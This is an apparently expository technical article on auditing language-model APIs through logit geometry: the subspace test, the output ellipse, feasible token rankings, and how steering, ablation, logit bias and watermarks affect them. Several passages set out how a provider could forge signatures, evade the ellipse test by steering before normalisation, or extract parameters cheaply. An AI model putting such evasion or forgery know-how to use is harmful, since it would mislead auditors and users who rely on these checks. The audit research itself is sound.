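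Models with tied weights use one matrix as both the unembedding and the input embedding, which turns each token into a vector. Freezing W in such a model therefore also freezes the input embedding, and a provider who trains the input embedding to improve how the model processes certain words also changes the logit subspace. Pythia keeps the two matrices separate, so this does not apply to it.

When a model shares one matrix between its input embeddings and its output layer, a LoRA adapter can apply to one use and not the other. Hugging Face's *PEFT documentation* lists a weight-tying setting for adapters, which is off by default. An adapter on the input side alone leaves the logit subspace unchanged if the provider doesn't merge it into the shared weights.

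### Why the test is one-sided

Finlayson and colleagues also proposed using the test to catch companies that sell an open model in breach of its licence. If the outputs fit the open model's subspace, the company has almost certainly used that model's W, since two separately trained models would practically never share a subspace by chance. Finlayson and colleagues call the test one-sided because a company could fine-tune the model slightly to avoid detection, so a failure to fit doesn't rule out that the company used it.

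Yang and Wu's dimension count partly closes this gap, because a W with a low-rank correction still shares most of its dimensions with the original. A company could defeat the count by adding a little noise to every entry of W, but the residuals would still be small if ΔW is small, whereas those of an unrelated model would be large. Measuring how far the subspace has moved should therefore be harder to evade than a yes-or-no test or a dimension count, although neither paper tests such a measure against deliberate noise.

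A match is also less convincing if the provider wants to fake one. Finlayson and colleagues (2025) call the subspace a "linear signature" and describe it as easy to forge. A forger extracts the subspace through the API and moves other outputs into it. They did this with outputs from several open models, choosing the point in the target subspace that best preserved the probabilities of the tokens the models had in common. A provider that had replaced a model could do the same to the logprobs it returns.

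A clear, repeatable residual is good evidence that W or the processing after it has changed, but a match does not show whether the lower layers have changed.

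## Finer signatures: the output ellipse and the set of possible token rankings

The linear test uses only one of the two constraints that a transformer's final steps put on its outputs. The unembedding matrix W keeps the logits in a subspace, and the normalisation just before W keeps them on a curved surface within it. Finlayson and colleagues (2025) call this surface the model's ellipse and argue that it is much harder to copy than the subspace.

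### Why the outputs lie on an ellipse

RMSNorm gives every normalised vector x̂ a length of almost exactly √d, so all these vectors lie on a sphere. The steps from x̂ to the centred logits amount to one matrix multiplication and one added constant. Write C for the centring step, M for the combined matrix CW·diag(γ), and b for the constant vector CWβ. The centred logits are then

c = Mx̂ + b

The singular value decomposition splits M into three factors, USVᵀ, which act on the sphere in turn:

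1. Vᵀ rotates the sphere, which maps it onto itself.
2. S stretches each of the d axes by its own factor, which turns the sphere into an ellipsoid.
3. U places the ellipsoid in the v-dimensional space of logits, and b shifts its centre. ∎

With layer normalisation, the entries of x̂ also sum to zero, so the sphere and the ellipsoid both have one dimension fewer.

Suppose a model has three tokens and a width of two, and W has rows (2, 0), (0, 1) and (−2, −1). Let γ be all ones and β zero. The vector x̂ = (1, 1) has the required length of √2 and gives the logits 2, 1 and −3. The logits 4, 2 and −6 also lie in the subspace, so they pass the linear test, but they fail the ellipse test because they would need x̂ = (2, 2), which is twice the required length.

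The ellipse can also detect a real update that the linear test misses. If a provider retrains only γ and changes it to (1, 1.1), the same x̂ gives logits of 2, 1.1 and −3.1, which are still in the old subspace but no longer on the old ellipse.

### The distance test

For an output that has passed the linear test, someone who knows W, γ and β can measure its distance from the ellipse by running the last layer backwards:

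1. Centre the logprobs to get c.
2. Multiply c by the pseudoinverse of CW, a matrix that undoes multiplication by CW. This gives the final hidden state h.
3. Subtract β from h and divide by γ, entry by entry. This gives x̂.
4. Divide the length of x̂ by √d. The distance is the difference between the result and 1.

Finlayson and colleagues' formula uses the pseudoinverse of W in step 2. In general, this gives the right h only if every column of W already has mean zero, so an auditor should use the pseudoinverse of CW instead.

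Finlayson and colleagues tried the test on four open models and the second-to-last checkpoint of one of them. The models were Olmo 2 7B from the Allen Institute for AI, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss 20B, and the extra checkpoint was from Olmo 2. They first moved each output into the other models' subspaces so that it would pass the linear test. Each output was still several orders of magnitude closer to the model that produced it than to any other, on a plot with a scale from 10⁻⁶ to 10². The test also distinguished Olmo 2 from its second-to-last checkpoint.

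The Olmo result matters most to an auditor because a provider's update is more like further training than a switch from Qwen to Llama. However, the result covers only one pair of checkpoints, and nobody in this experiment deliberately tried to put the outputs on the wrong ellipse.

Genuine outputs lie slightly inside the ellipse because the constant ε in the normalisation makes x̂ a little shorter than √d. Finlayson and colleagues found a smaller effect in a Llama 3 model of width 4,096 than in a model of width 64.

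### What an outsider would have to pay

Anyone who doesn't have W, γ and β has to work out the ellipse from the model's outputs. The general equation of such a surface has d(d + 3)/2 unknown coefficients, and each output supplies one equation. For a width d of 4,096, finding the ellipse takes 8,394,752 outputs, whereas finding the subspace takes only 4,096. In the worst case, forging even one new point takes on the order of d² outputs, because with fewer there is always an ellipse that passes through all the known outputs and misses the forged point.

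If the API returns only a few logprobs at a time, each output takes a number of queries proportional to d. The prompts also have to get longer once the attacker has used up all the single-token ones. The total cost therefore grows slightly faster than d³. Finlayson and colleagues estimated it from OpenAI's prices on 16 September 2025:

| Model | Width | Outputs needed | Query cost |
|---|---|---|---|
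| Pythia-70m | 512 | 131,327 | Not applicable |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | 1,180,415 | $1,056 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 4,650 (upper limit) | 10,813,574 | $150,699 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 8,192 | 33,558,527 | $16,487,421 (at gpt-4-turbo prices) |

The true width of gpt-3.5-turbo makes little difference here. If the cost grows with the cube of the width, it would be about $147,000 for a width of 4,608 and $103,000 for 4,096.

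Computing time is a bigger obstacle than money. Fitting the ellipse means solving about d² equations in about d² unknowns. The usual methods take time of order d⁶, so doubling the width d multiplies the time by 64. Finlayson and colleagues timed fits in 8 to 256 dimensions on 64 processors and extrapolated to thousands of years for a typical 70-billion-parameter model, though they warn against taking the figure literally. The memory required grows with d⁴, which made graphics processors impractical for large models, and approximate methods were too inaccurate.

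The method works on very small models. Finlayson and colleagues recovered the ellipse of a 1-million-parameter model with a width of 64. Carlini and colleagues had earlier recovered W up to a rotation by fitting an ellipse on Pythia-14M.

Noise in the API's outputs would make the fit even harder. In *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, Khilar (2026) added noise to the logits of a toy model with a width of 64. The singular values gave the correct width at every noise level, even when the noise was about as large as the logits, but the error in the W recovered from the ellipse grew in proportion to the noise.

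### Who can use the ellipse

Checking an output takes little computation by comparison. For Llama 3.1 8B, once the auditor has computed the pseudoinverse, each check takes one multiplication by a 4,096-by-128,256 matrix. As in the linear test, the auditor needs only one output, which can come from any prompt.

Finlayson and colleagues propose using this difference in difficulty to settle disputes. A provider would give its ellipse to a trusted third party, who could later check whether a contested output came from the model. The researchers compare this scheme to a message authentication code, in which the sender and receiver use a shared secret key to verify messages.

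A forger could still save genuine outputs and string them together so that their top tokens spell out a chosen text. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that the verifier could guard against this by keeping a database of all past outputs, or by using the logprobs to reconstruct the text before each token and checking for inconsistencies.

Like a shared key, the ellipse protects only against forgery by people who don't have its parameters. A provider knows its own W, γ and β, so even after replacing the model it could take any vector of logits, find the closest hidden state, rescale x̂ to length √d and return logprobs that lie exactly on the original model's ellipse. The ellipse is therefore strong evidence against a reseller who falsely claims to serve a closed model, but much weaker evidence against the company that trained it. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters and use them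 to check or forge its signature.

### Which token rankings a model can produce

In June 2026, Finlayson and colleagues described a signature that requires only the ranking of tokens from most to least probable, not the probabilities themselves. They call a ranking feasible for W if some hidden state h produces logits Wh in that order. For instance, if W is the single column (1, 0, −1), a positive h ranks the tokens 1, 2, 3 and a negative h ranks them 3, 2, 1, so the other four rankings are infeasible.

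There are v! possible orders of v tokens, but the number that W can produce grows only like v²ᵈ. A random matrix with seven rows and three columns can produce 352 of 5,040 orders, or 7%. With 32,000 tokens and a width of 400, a model can produce about 4 × 10²⁶⁰⁸ orders out of roughly 10¹³⁰²⁷¹. A full ranking from one model is therefore extremely unlikely to be possible for another.

To check whether a ranking of the top k tokens is feasible, the auditor looks for an h that satisfies these inequalities, where wᵢ is now the row of W for the token in place i:

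w₁·h > w₂·h > … > wₖ·h

wₖ·h > wⱼ·h for every token j outside the top k

Every inequality is linear in h, so a linear-programming solver can determine whether a solution exists. If a ranking of the top k tokens is infeasible, every longer ranking that begins with it is infeasible too. A binary search can therefore find the smallest infeasible k, which Finlayson and colleagues call the feasibility boundary.

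When k is at most d, the k rows are usually linearly independent, so some h can give those tokens any logits and satisfy the upper line of inequalities. But the same h must also keep tens of thousands of other tokens below them, which can be impossible even when k is much smaller than d.

The one-step result for Pythia-70m comes from a comparison in which Finlayson and colleagues tested the same 100 full rankings against several matrices. The rankings came from the model's second-to-last checkpoint, whose own W could produce them all, apart from occasional numerical errors in the solver. The W from one training step later could produce none of them in full, but its boundary was still above the model's width of 512. The boundary was below 512 for the final checkpoint, lower still for a Pythia-70m trained on slightly different data, and below 100 for an untrained matrix.

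The ranking test is this sensitive because the vocabulary is large. If the logits of 50,304 tokens span 20 units, neighbours in the ranking are only 0.0004 apart on average. A tiny change to W can therefore make thousands of neighbouring tokens swap places, and only the 512 numbers in h can be adjusted to reverse those swaps.

They also tested one ranking from the larger Olmo 3 8B against the W of Olmo 3 8B Instruct, a version further trained to follow instructions. Both models have a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 100,352. The boundary was at k = 2,481, so the instruct version could have produced the order of the top 2,480 tokens but not the top 2,481. Each feasibility check took two to three minutes, and the whole search took about half an hour. A single ranking only roughly indicates the typical boundary, but it suggests that an auditor would need the order of thousands of tokens to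 distinguish a large model from its fine-tuned version.

Very short rankings carry almost no information about W. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) argues that the low rank of the last layer doesn't restrict which token comes first. In theory, some tokens can never come first, but *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice* (Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez, 2022) concluded that most practitioners needn't worry about them. For random matrices with 10,000 rows and 100 columns, Finlayson and colleagues found that the share of rankings that were feasible fell from high to low as the ranking length k rose from 9 to 16.

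A customer can sometimes obtain a longer ranking than the API returns. Finlayson and colleagues point out that if the API lets customers ban tokens, a customer can ban the top token, see which one replaces it, and repeat. Under OpenAI's 2024 limit of 300 biased tokens, this would give the top 301 tokens at most, far short of 2,481.

### What the hardness result covers

Finlayson and colleagues proved that finding a matrix of a given width that can produce a given set of rankings is ∃R-hard. This means it is at least as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. The class ∃R contains NP, so a fast method for this problem would also solve thousands of well-known problems for which nobody has found one.

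The proof uses matrices with two columns, so each token is a point in the plane and h is a direction. The ranking orders the points by how far they lie in that direction. As h turns through half a circle, the ranking changes by one swap of neighbours at a time until it has reversed, for example from 123 to 132, 312 and 321. With five or more points, some lists of rankings obey these swapping rules but match no arrangement of points. *A universality theorem for allowable sequences with applications* (Hoffmann and Merckx, 2018) shows that deciding whether a list matches an arrangement is as hard as any problem in ∃R. A fast way to build W from rankings would also solve this decision problem.

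The theorem therefore covers forged parameters, meaning a new matrix that can produce the same rankings as the original, but not forged outputs. Passing off one new ranking as the model's may not require the whole matrix, and Finlayson and colleagues say that how hard this is remains an open question for both the ranking signature and the ellipse. Their 2025 paper used the weaker definition of forgery, in which a single new output that passes the check is enough. "Unforgeable" in the title of the 2026 paper and "forgery-resistant" in the title of the earlier one therefore refer to different kinds of forgery.

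The theorem also concerns the worst case, and typical matrices might be easier. In a small test, Finlayson and colleagues tried to fit a matrix to rankings from a random one with 128 rows and 64 columns. With 48 rankings, three of five attempts succeeded, but none of the fitted matrices could produce any of 2,000 further rankings from the original. With more than 50 rankings, the fit generally failed. These results are evidence only against the gradient descent method they used, since a better algorithm might succeed.

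An approximate copy of W is much easier to get. Finlayson and colleagues treated each full ranking as a vector of positions and applied singular value decomposition to many of them, as Carlini and colleagues had done with logits. The singular values dropped after the d-th, which revealed the width, and the leading directions approximated the logit subspace. For Pythia-70m, this copy was too coarse to pass the ranking test, with a feasibility boundary of only about 360 to 390. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that a provider could return the order of the top d tokens, which is enough to show the signature but gives a poorer copy of W than a sibling model's matrix would.

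### Does quantisation change the signatures?

Finlayson and colleagues' two papers appear to disagree about the effect of quantisation. The ellipse paper says it should have none, because providers generally don't quantise the last layer. The ranking paper reports that lowering the precision of the weights changed the signature completely.

Both statements can be true, because they concern different matrices. If a provider rounds only the layers below W, the model computes slightly different hidden states, but the ellipse and the feasible rankings stay the same. If the provider rounds W too, the set of feasible rankings changes almost entirely, and the ellipse moves by an amount that depends on the rounding error. The ellipse paper's claim assumes that providers follow the usual practice, and the auditor can't be sure that a particular provider does.

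Carlini and colleagues ran Llama-7B with 8-bit and 4-bit weights and recovered the same width each time. This doesn't settle the question, because rounding W doesn't change the width d, which is its number of columns.

The precision of the arithmetic also affects rankings. If a server computes logits in bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, values between 8 and 16 come in steps of 1/16. Many tokens in a large vocabulary will then tie, and their order in the API's response is arbitrary. An unmodified model could fail the full ranking test because of these ties alone. An auditor should therefore leave out the inequalities between tokens whose logits are too close to tell apart, though this makes the test less sensitive.

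### Both signatures depend only on the last layer

The ellipse depends on W, γ and β, while the set of feasible rankings depends only on the column space of W, since the feasible rankings are the token orders given by vectors in the logit subspace. The ranking signature therefore can't detect a change that preserves this subspace, such as a retrained γ. Its advantage over the linear test is that it needs only the order of the tokens.

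As Finlayson and colleagues define it, a model's ranking signature depends only on W, so their claim that any change to the model's weights changes the signature completely can apply only to changes in W. If a provider fine-tunes the attention layers or adds a hidden prompt, the new h gives another point on the same ellipse and another feasible ranking.

The lower layers do affect which points on the ellipse the model reaches. Khilar built a toy model of width 64 whose inputs varied in only eight dimensions before passing through a nonlinear layer. The outputs spanned 40 dimensions and fitted an ellipsoid normally, so neither the subspace nor the ellipse revealed the bottleneck. But small neighbourhoods of outputs had only seven or eight dimensions. Even this measurement reveals little about the weights, because 1,792 of the 2,048 parameters in the nonlinear layer's input matrix could change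 without affecting any output.

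## Steering in the residual stream and why the logit subspace stays the same

Retraining the lower layers changes which points a model reaches on its ellipse. A provider can also change them without altering any weights, by editing the residual stream while the model runs. Anthropic did this publicly in May 2024 with Claude 3 Sonnet. Its researchers had found a feature, a specific combination of neurons, that became active when the model read about the Golden Gate Bridge or saw a picture of it. When they turned this feature up, the model mentioned the bridge in most of its replies. If a user asked how to spend $10, it recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll.

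Anthropic's *Golden Gate Claude*, the page that announced the demo, says the method changed the model's internal activations, without using a system prompt or fine-tuning. In a 24 May blog post also titled *Golden Gate Claude*, Willison (2024) likewise describes Anthropic as boosting features during inference. The demo stayed online for 24 hours.

Anthropic announced its steering, and the effect was obvious from the text. A provider could also steer a model secretly and much more gently, so that no single reply looks odd. This would usually leave the logit subspace, the ellipse and the feasible rankings unchanged.

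### How a provider steers a model

The simplest method adds a fixed vector to the residual stream. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, study the common "difference of means" recipe:

1. Collect texts that show the desired behaviour and texts that don't. They used 500 of each.
2. Run the model on both sets, record the residual vectors at one layer, and average each set.
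3. Subtract the second average from the first. The result is the steering vector s.
4. During inference, replace the residual vector x at that layer with x + αs, where the strength α is a number the provider chooses.

Another method, clamping, uses a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network trained to rebuild the activations from a long list of features. The provider sets one feature's coefficient to a chosen value, whatever the prompt. Taimeskhanov and colleagues cite Anthropic's demonstration of clamping on Claude 3 Sonnet.

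### Why the geometry stays the same

Taimeskhanov and colleagues write the steered logits in a form that makes the argument short. In the notation used so far, it is

ℓ(α) = W · norm(x + αs + R(α))

Here norm is the final normalisation, including its scale γ and any offset β. R(α) is the sum of everything the later layers add, including any changes the steering causes in their outputs. The term αs appears unchanged because additions to the residual stream persist.

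Three facts follow from this formula:

1. Whatever stands inside the brackets, norm turns it into some hidden state h. The logits are Wh, so they lie in the same subspace as before.
2. The normalisation rescales its input to length √d before it applies γ and β. The steered x̂ is therefore on the same sphere, and the centred logits are on the same ellipse.
3. The steered ranking is feasible, because the steered h produces it. ∎

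The proof assumes nothing about s and holds for any strength and any layer before the final normalisation. It also holds if the provider adds several vectors at once or switches the steering on only for certain topics.

Steering can still change the text completely, because the subspace and the ellipse only limit which outputs are possible across all hidden states. They don't determine which of those outputs a given prompt should produce.

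Steering can still change the ellipse very slightly, because the constant ε makes the length of x̂ fall short of √d by a fraction of about ε/(2m), where m is the mean square of the entries of x. With ε = 10⁻⁵ and m = 1, the shortfall is 0.0005%. A steering vector that doubles the length of x reduces this shortfall to a quarter. An auditor would need extremely precise logprobs to detect the change.

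Nobody appears to have published a test of whether a steered model's outputs stay in the model's own subspace or on its ellipse. The closest evidence is Yang and Wu's experiment with LoRA on attention layers. Like steering, this changes h but not W, and the outputs stayed in the original subspace. The invariance follows from the algebra, so an experiment would mainly check whether the steering code acts before the normalisation.

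### A model with four tokens

As a small example, a model has four tokens, a width of two, and a matrix W with rows (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). To keep the numbers simple, its normalisation scales vectors to length 1 instead of √2 and has no γ or β. Every output satisfies the linear equations ℓ₁ + ℓ₃ = 0 and ℓ₂ + ℓ₄ = 0, which define the logit subspace. Every output also satisfies ℓ₁² + ℓ₂² = 1, which defines the ellipse.

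For some prompt, the final residual vector is (3, 4), which has length 5 and normalises to (0.6, 0.8). The provider steers by adding (1, −1), which gives (4, 3), or (0.8, 0.6) after normalisation. The table compares the outputs in these two cases with those in a third, where the provider adds (0.4, 0) after normalisation.

| Change | Vector that W multiplies | Logits | Probability of token 1 | ℓ₁² + ℓ₂² |
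|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6, 0.8, −0.6, −0.8 | 36.1% | 1 |
| (1, −1) before normalisation | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8, 0.6, −0.8, −0.6 | 44.1% | 1 |
| (0.4, 0) after normalisation | (1.0, 0.8) | 1.0, 0.8, −1.0, −0.8 | 47.2% | 1.64 |

Steering before the normalisation makes token 1 the most probable token instead of token 2, but the output still satisfies all three rules. Taken alone, it is indistinguishable from an ordinary reply to another prompt.

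The rankings don't reveal the steering either. The two linear rules force tokens 1 and 3 to mirror each other, and likewise tokens 2 and 4, so only 8 of the 24 orders are feasible. The original order (2, 1, 3, 4) and the steered order (1, 2, 4, 3) are both among those eight.

The vector added after the normalisation also passes the linear test and produces the feasible order 1, 2, 4, 3. It fails only the ellipse test, because nothing rescales the sum. A fixed vector added at this point moves the whole ellipse without changing its shape, just as a change to β would. Some outputs then fall outside the old ellipse and others inside it. For example, a prompt whose residual vector is (−3, 4) gives the sum (−0.2, 0.8), whose length is only 0.82.

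A provider can therefore avoid the ellipse test by steering earlier, in the residual stream inside the network, which Taimeskhanov and colleagues describe as the most common place to steer.

### When ablation removes a dimension

Directional ablation replaces x with x − (x·u)u, where u is a direction of length 1. The method comes from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), and researchers have since applied it to other behaviours.

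Suppose a provider ablates u after every layer, including the last, in a model with RMSNorm and no offset β. The outputs then lose a dimension:

1. The final residual vector satisfies x·u = 0.
2. RMSNorm only multiplies x by a number, so x̂·u = 0 as well. The possible x̂ fill d − 1 dimensions.
3. The centred logits are Mx̂ for the fixed matrix M = CW·diag(γ). A matrix can't increase the number of dimensions, so the outputs span at most d − 1. ∎

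In the four-token model, ablating the direction (0, 1) turns (3, 4) into (3, 0), which normalises to (1, 0) and gives the logits 1, 0, −1 and 0. Other prompts produce either these logits or their negatives, so all the outputs lie on a line, whereas the original outputs spanned a plane. The new outputs still obey the three rules.

An auditor who checks outputs one at a time against the old subspace and ellipse will therefore find nothing wrong. The loss shows up only in a dimension count over more than d outputs, and it is small compared with the error in such counts. For example, the count for GPT-2 small was 11 too low even without ablation. The auditor therefore needs a count for the reference model, made with the same prompts and numerical precision, for comparison.

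An auditor who knows W and γ can search more easily by running the last layer backwards to get x̂ for each output, then looking for a direction perpendicular to all of them. If the auditor knew u exactly, one full output would be enough to check whether x̂·u is zero. But a provider's direction depends on the examples used to compute it. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) fitted a direction for the same behaviour on two halves of a dataset, and the two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.82, where 1 means identical. An auditor whose direction was only that close to u would generally still get a nonzero dot product with x̂.

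The result also depends on where the provider ablates. After an ablation at a middle layer, later layers can write the direction back, so the outputs may again span all d dimensions. *From Behavior to Mechanism* gives this as its reason for removing a direction found at layer 40 from all 80 layers of its model. This reduced the number of replies in which the model went off track from 21 to 9 out of 50 in one half of the experiment, and from 23 to 5 in the other. Every reply differed from its unablated counterpart, so the intervention changed the text even where it didn't change the behaviour.

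Ablating a direction at every layer isn't enough to remove a dimension from the logit subspace if the code acts only on each layer's input, because the last layer can still write the direction back. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) describes a stricter recipe, which ablates at the input, in the middle and at the final output of the blocks. With RMSNorm and no offset, this recipe would remove a dimension, as would a single ablation after the last layer, the setting that *Centered Ablation* (2026) analyses. That paper also allows partial ablation, which subtracts only a fraction of the component. Subtracting 90% leaves a tenth of the component, so the dimension remains but its singular value shrinks.

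Other designs can hide the loss. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the entries after the ablation, which generally restores a component along u. The model then loses a further dimension only if the entries of u average zero. An offset β can also hide the loss by adding the same vector to every output, which brings the count back up to d. Subtracting the average output removes β and reveals the lower count. However, Carlini and colleagues recognised layer normalisation by the same fall from d to d − 1 after this subtraction, so an auditor who doesn't know the model's design could confuse layer normalisation with an ablation.

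A provider can also build the ablation into the weights. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* proves that ablation is equivalent to removing u from the output of every matrix that writes to the residual stream. If W is separate from the input embedding, this edit doesn't change W and has the same effect on the logits as ablation during inference. If the weights are tied, the edit changes W too. The new logits still lie in the old subspace, but they generally don't lie on the old ellipse if the entries of γ differ.

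These consequences for the logits are all derivations. No published experiment appears to have counted the dimensions of an ablated model's outputs.

### When clamping makes dimensions hard to see

Unlike ablation, clamping a feature to a nonzero value doesn't remove a dimension. If the provider fixes x·u at a nonzero value c just before the normalisation, the normalisation then divides by the length of x, which varies between prompts, so x̂·u varies too. Ablation sets c = 0, so x̂·u stays zero whatever the length of x.

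For example, if the provider fixes the second coordinate at 4 in the four-token model, the residual vectors (3, 4) and (0, 4) normalise to (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1), which span the plane. The clamp restricts the outputs to the upper half of the circle, since the second coordinate is always positive, but a dimension count can't detect this restriction.

Very strong clamping or steering can nevertheless make a finite sample of outputs look lower-dimensional. Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that as the steering strength α grows, the steered logits approach W·norm(s), which depends on the steering vector s but not on the prompt. Later layers can't prevent this because they normalise their inputs, which keeps their contributions bounded. The proof assumes the provider steers every position in the text.

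The same formula determines how quickly the differences between prompts disappear. At large α, the part of the residual vector that varies between prompts stays about the same size while αs keeps growing. After normalisation, the differences between outputs therefore shrink roughly in proportion to 1/α. Once they fall below the API's rounding error, the auditor can no longer count the dimensions they span.

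In the four-token model, two prompts with residual vectors (3, 4) and (−3, 4) give very different logits. If the provider adds (100, 0) to both, the vectors become (103, 4) and (97, 4). Both then give logits of 1.00, 0.04, −1.00 and −0.04 when rounded to two decimals. The exact logits still span two dimensions, but the rounded ones span only one.

A provider would have little reason to steer this strongly. Taimeskhanov and colleagues found that steering with a vector meant to express joy, at a strength of 200, put words such as "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter" among the most probable next tokens. A user would notice the problem long before an auditor had collected thousands of full outputs. At strengths that leave the model usable, there is no general reason to expect the count to fall. Nobody appears to have tested this prediction by measuring the singular values of a strongly steered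 model's outputs.

### How steering moves the logits

Steering usually leaves the subspace the same but changes the values within it. Taimeskhanov and colleagues analysed these changes in a simplified model with no final normalisation and no layers above the steering. In that model, the steered logits are W(h + αs), so each token's logit changes with α at a constant rate gᵢ = wᵢ·s, where wᵢ is the token's row of W.

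The probabilities change less simply, because they depend on all the logits. The slope of log pᵢ with respect to α is gᵢ − ḡ, where ḡ is the average of all tokens' rates, weighted by their current probabilities. As α rises, probability moves to tokens with high rates, so ḡ rises. A typical token therefore becomes more probable until ḡ exceeds its rate, and less probable after that. Taimeskhanov and colleagues call this pattern a "bump". The exceptions are the tokens with the highest rate, which become more probable throughout, and those with the lowest rate, which become less probable throughout.

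They then tested the prediction on eleven language models, from a small GPT-style network to models with several billion parameters. Most of the tokens they tracked showed the bump, while a few kept rising and dominated at high strengths. They also used another model to judge whether sampled replies expressed the intended concept. The probability that a reply did so mostly followed an S-shaped curve as the strength increased. In some of the exceptions, punctuation marks became the most probable tokens and the text degenerated.

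The theory also predicts that, in a model that fits its training data perfectly, steering raises the average prediction error in proportion to α² when α is small. Individual logprobs change in proportion to α, so a weak steering vector can shift particular logprobs noticeably while barely affecting overall performance. On a million tokens of web text, the measured error followed the predicted U shape around α = 0 and levelled off at high strengths.

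How much a steering vector changes the target token's probability depends strongly on the layer where it is added. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, measured this on simple completion tasks, such as naming the country of a capital city. On Google's Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, steering at the middle layer had no effect on these completions, while steering near layer 22 worked. A vector for refusing requests worked at the middle layer of a small Llama model, so the best layer also depends on the behaviour.

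Billa proposes that a steering vector works if multiplying it by W gives the target token a high score. To predict this, he applied the final normalisation and W to the residual stream at each layer and measured how often the correct token came first. Across 24 pairs of contrasting concepts in five models, each pair's best accuracy on this measure had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with its largest steering effect. One vector for continents raised the target token's probability by 77 percentage points on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, whereas vectors for odd and even numbers typically raised it by less than one point.

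These correlations come from carefully matched tasks. Among Billa's five original task types, which varied in format and number of answers, the correlation between tasks was only 0.18 and not statistically significant. Part of the relationship between layers comes from depth, since both the score and the steering effect increase towards the end of the network. After he controlled for depth, the pooled correlation between layers was 0.51.

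Billa also measured how much small random changes at each layer moved the output logits. Steering tended to be least successful at the layers where random changes had the largest effect, with a pooled correlation of −0.71. A steering vector that fails to produce the intended word may therefore still change many other logits. Those changes matter as much as the intended one to an auditor comparing logprobs with a reference.

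Even a steering vector that works on average often fails on individual prompts. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, steered Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 datasets of two-choice questions about a model's behaviour and attitudes. For each of 500 test questions per dataset, he calculated the desired answer's logit minus the undesired answer's, with and without steering. An auditor can compute the same difference from the two answers' logprobs.

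Steering moved the logit difference in the wrong direction on about a third of the questions, with the share ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets. On the six datasets where steering worked best, it raised the difference by 2.1 to 3.2 on average, which multiplies the odds of the desired answer by roughly 8 to 23. On the six where it worked worst, it moved about half the answers in the wrong direction.

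Braun found that steering was more reliable when the individual examples used to build the vector pointed in similar directions. He compared seven ways of writing the training examples, but with each of them 29% to 43% of the test answers still moved the wrong way. The resulting vectors for the same behaviour had cosine similarities from 0.07 (almost perpendicular) to 0.86, yet they performed about equally well on average. Two providers could therefore steer the same model towards the same behaviour and change its logprobs in quite different ways.

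## Changes made after the logits are computed

A provider can also leave the network alone and change its logits just before sampling. This usually moves the outputs out of the logit subspace because only the softmax comes after the change. Steering keeps them in the subspace because the model still multiplies the steered vector by W. An auditor can measure the difference if the server calculates the returned logprobs after changing the logits. Some servers calculate them before the change, so the auditor has to look at the sampled tokens instead.

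### A fixed logit bias

In the simplest case, the provider adds the same vector b to the logits at every step. With C for the centring step, the centred output is

c = CWh + Cb

Every output is a weighted sum of the d columns of CW plus the fixed vector Cb, so the outputs span at most d + 1 dimensions.

In the four-token model, the unmodified logits 0.6, 0.8, −0.6 and −0.8 satisfy ℓ₁ + ℓ₃ = 0 and ℓ₂ + ℓ₄ = 0. Adding a bias of 0.5 to token 1 changes the logits to 1.1, 0.8, −0.6 and −0.8 and raises that token's probability from 36.1% to 48.2%. The raw logits now break only the first rule, but the auditor sees the centred values 0.975, 0.675, −0.725 and −0.925. These break both rules, since ℓ₁ + ℓ₃ is 0.25 and ℓ₂ + ℓ₄ is −0.25. Because centred values always sum to zero, the two rules are a single constraint. The new order, 1, 2, 3, 4, is also infeasible, because with this W, token 1 can rank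 above token 2 only if token 4 ranks above token 3.

Four tokens are too few to identify which one was biased, because a bonus on token 3, or a penalty on token 2 or 4, would leave the same residual. A real vocabulary is much more informative. Averaged over all tokens, the logit subspace contains at most a fraction d/v of the squared length of a single-token bias, which is about 3% for Llama 3.1 8B. A bias of 0.5 on a typical token therefore leaves a residual of about 0.48 at that token and usually very little elsewhere. The auditor should look for one large entry rather than rely on the residual's overall length, because rounding errors of 0.001 per logprob would add up to a length of about 0.36 over 128,256 tokens, which could almost hide the bias.

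A provider can pass the linear test by choosing b from within the subspace. In the four-token model, adding 0.5 to token 1's logit and subtracting 0.5 from token 3's is the same as adding (0.5, 0) to the normalised hidden state. Only the ellipse test detects this change. In a large model, such a bias would generally shift many other tokens' logits too.

### Watermarks

Some providers may bias logits for a harmless reason, to make their model's text recognisable later. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues introduced a well-known scheme for this in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023). At each step, a secret key and the preceding token determine a "green list" containing a fraction γ of the vocabulary. The server adds a constant δ to the logits of the green tokens. Someone with the key can later recompute the lists and count the green tokens in a text without access to the model (*On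 the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models*, 2023).

The number of added dimensions depends on how often the list changes. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) describes schemes in which the previous k tokens determine the list. With k = 0, the list never changes, and the watermark is a fixed bias that adds at most one dimension. With k = 1, each preceding token can have its own list, and each linearly independent list can add a dimension until the centred outputs fill all v − 1 available dimensions.

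An auditor could use this to find k. If k is 1, outputs from prompts that end in the same token share a list and span at most d + 1 dimensions, while prompts with different last tokens keep adding dimensions. In a chat service, the same formatting tokens may precede every reply, so the watermark would look like a fixed bias at the reply's first token. The auditor would then need logprobs from later positions.

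Varying the strength of the bias doesn't add further dimensions if the list stays the same, because all the bias vectors are multiples of one another. *Watermarkability* (2026) describes a controller that chooses the smallest bias needed to give the selected tokens 99% of the probability. With a single fixed list, the controller would add only one dimension.

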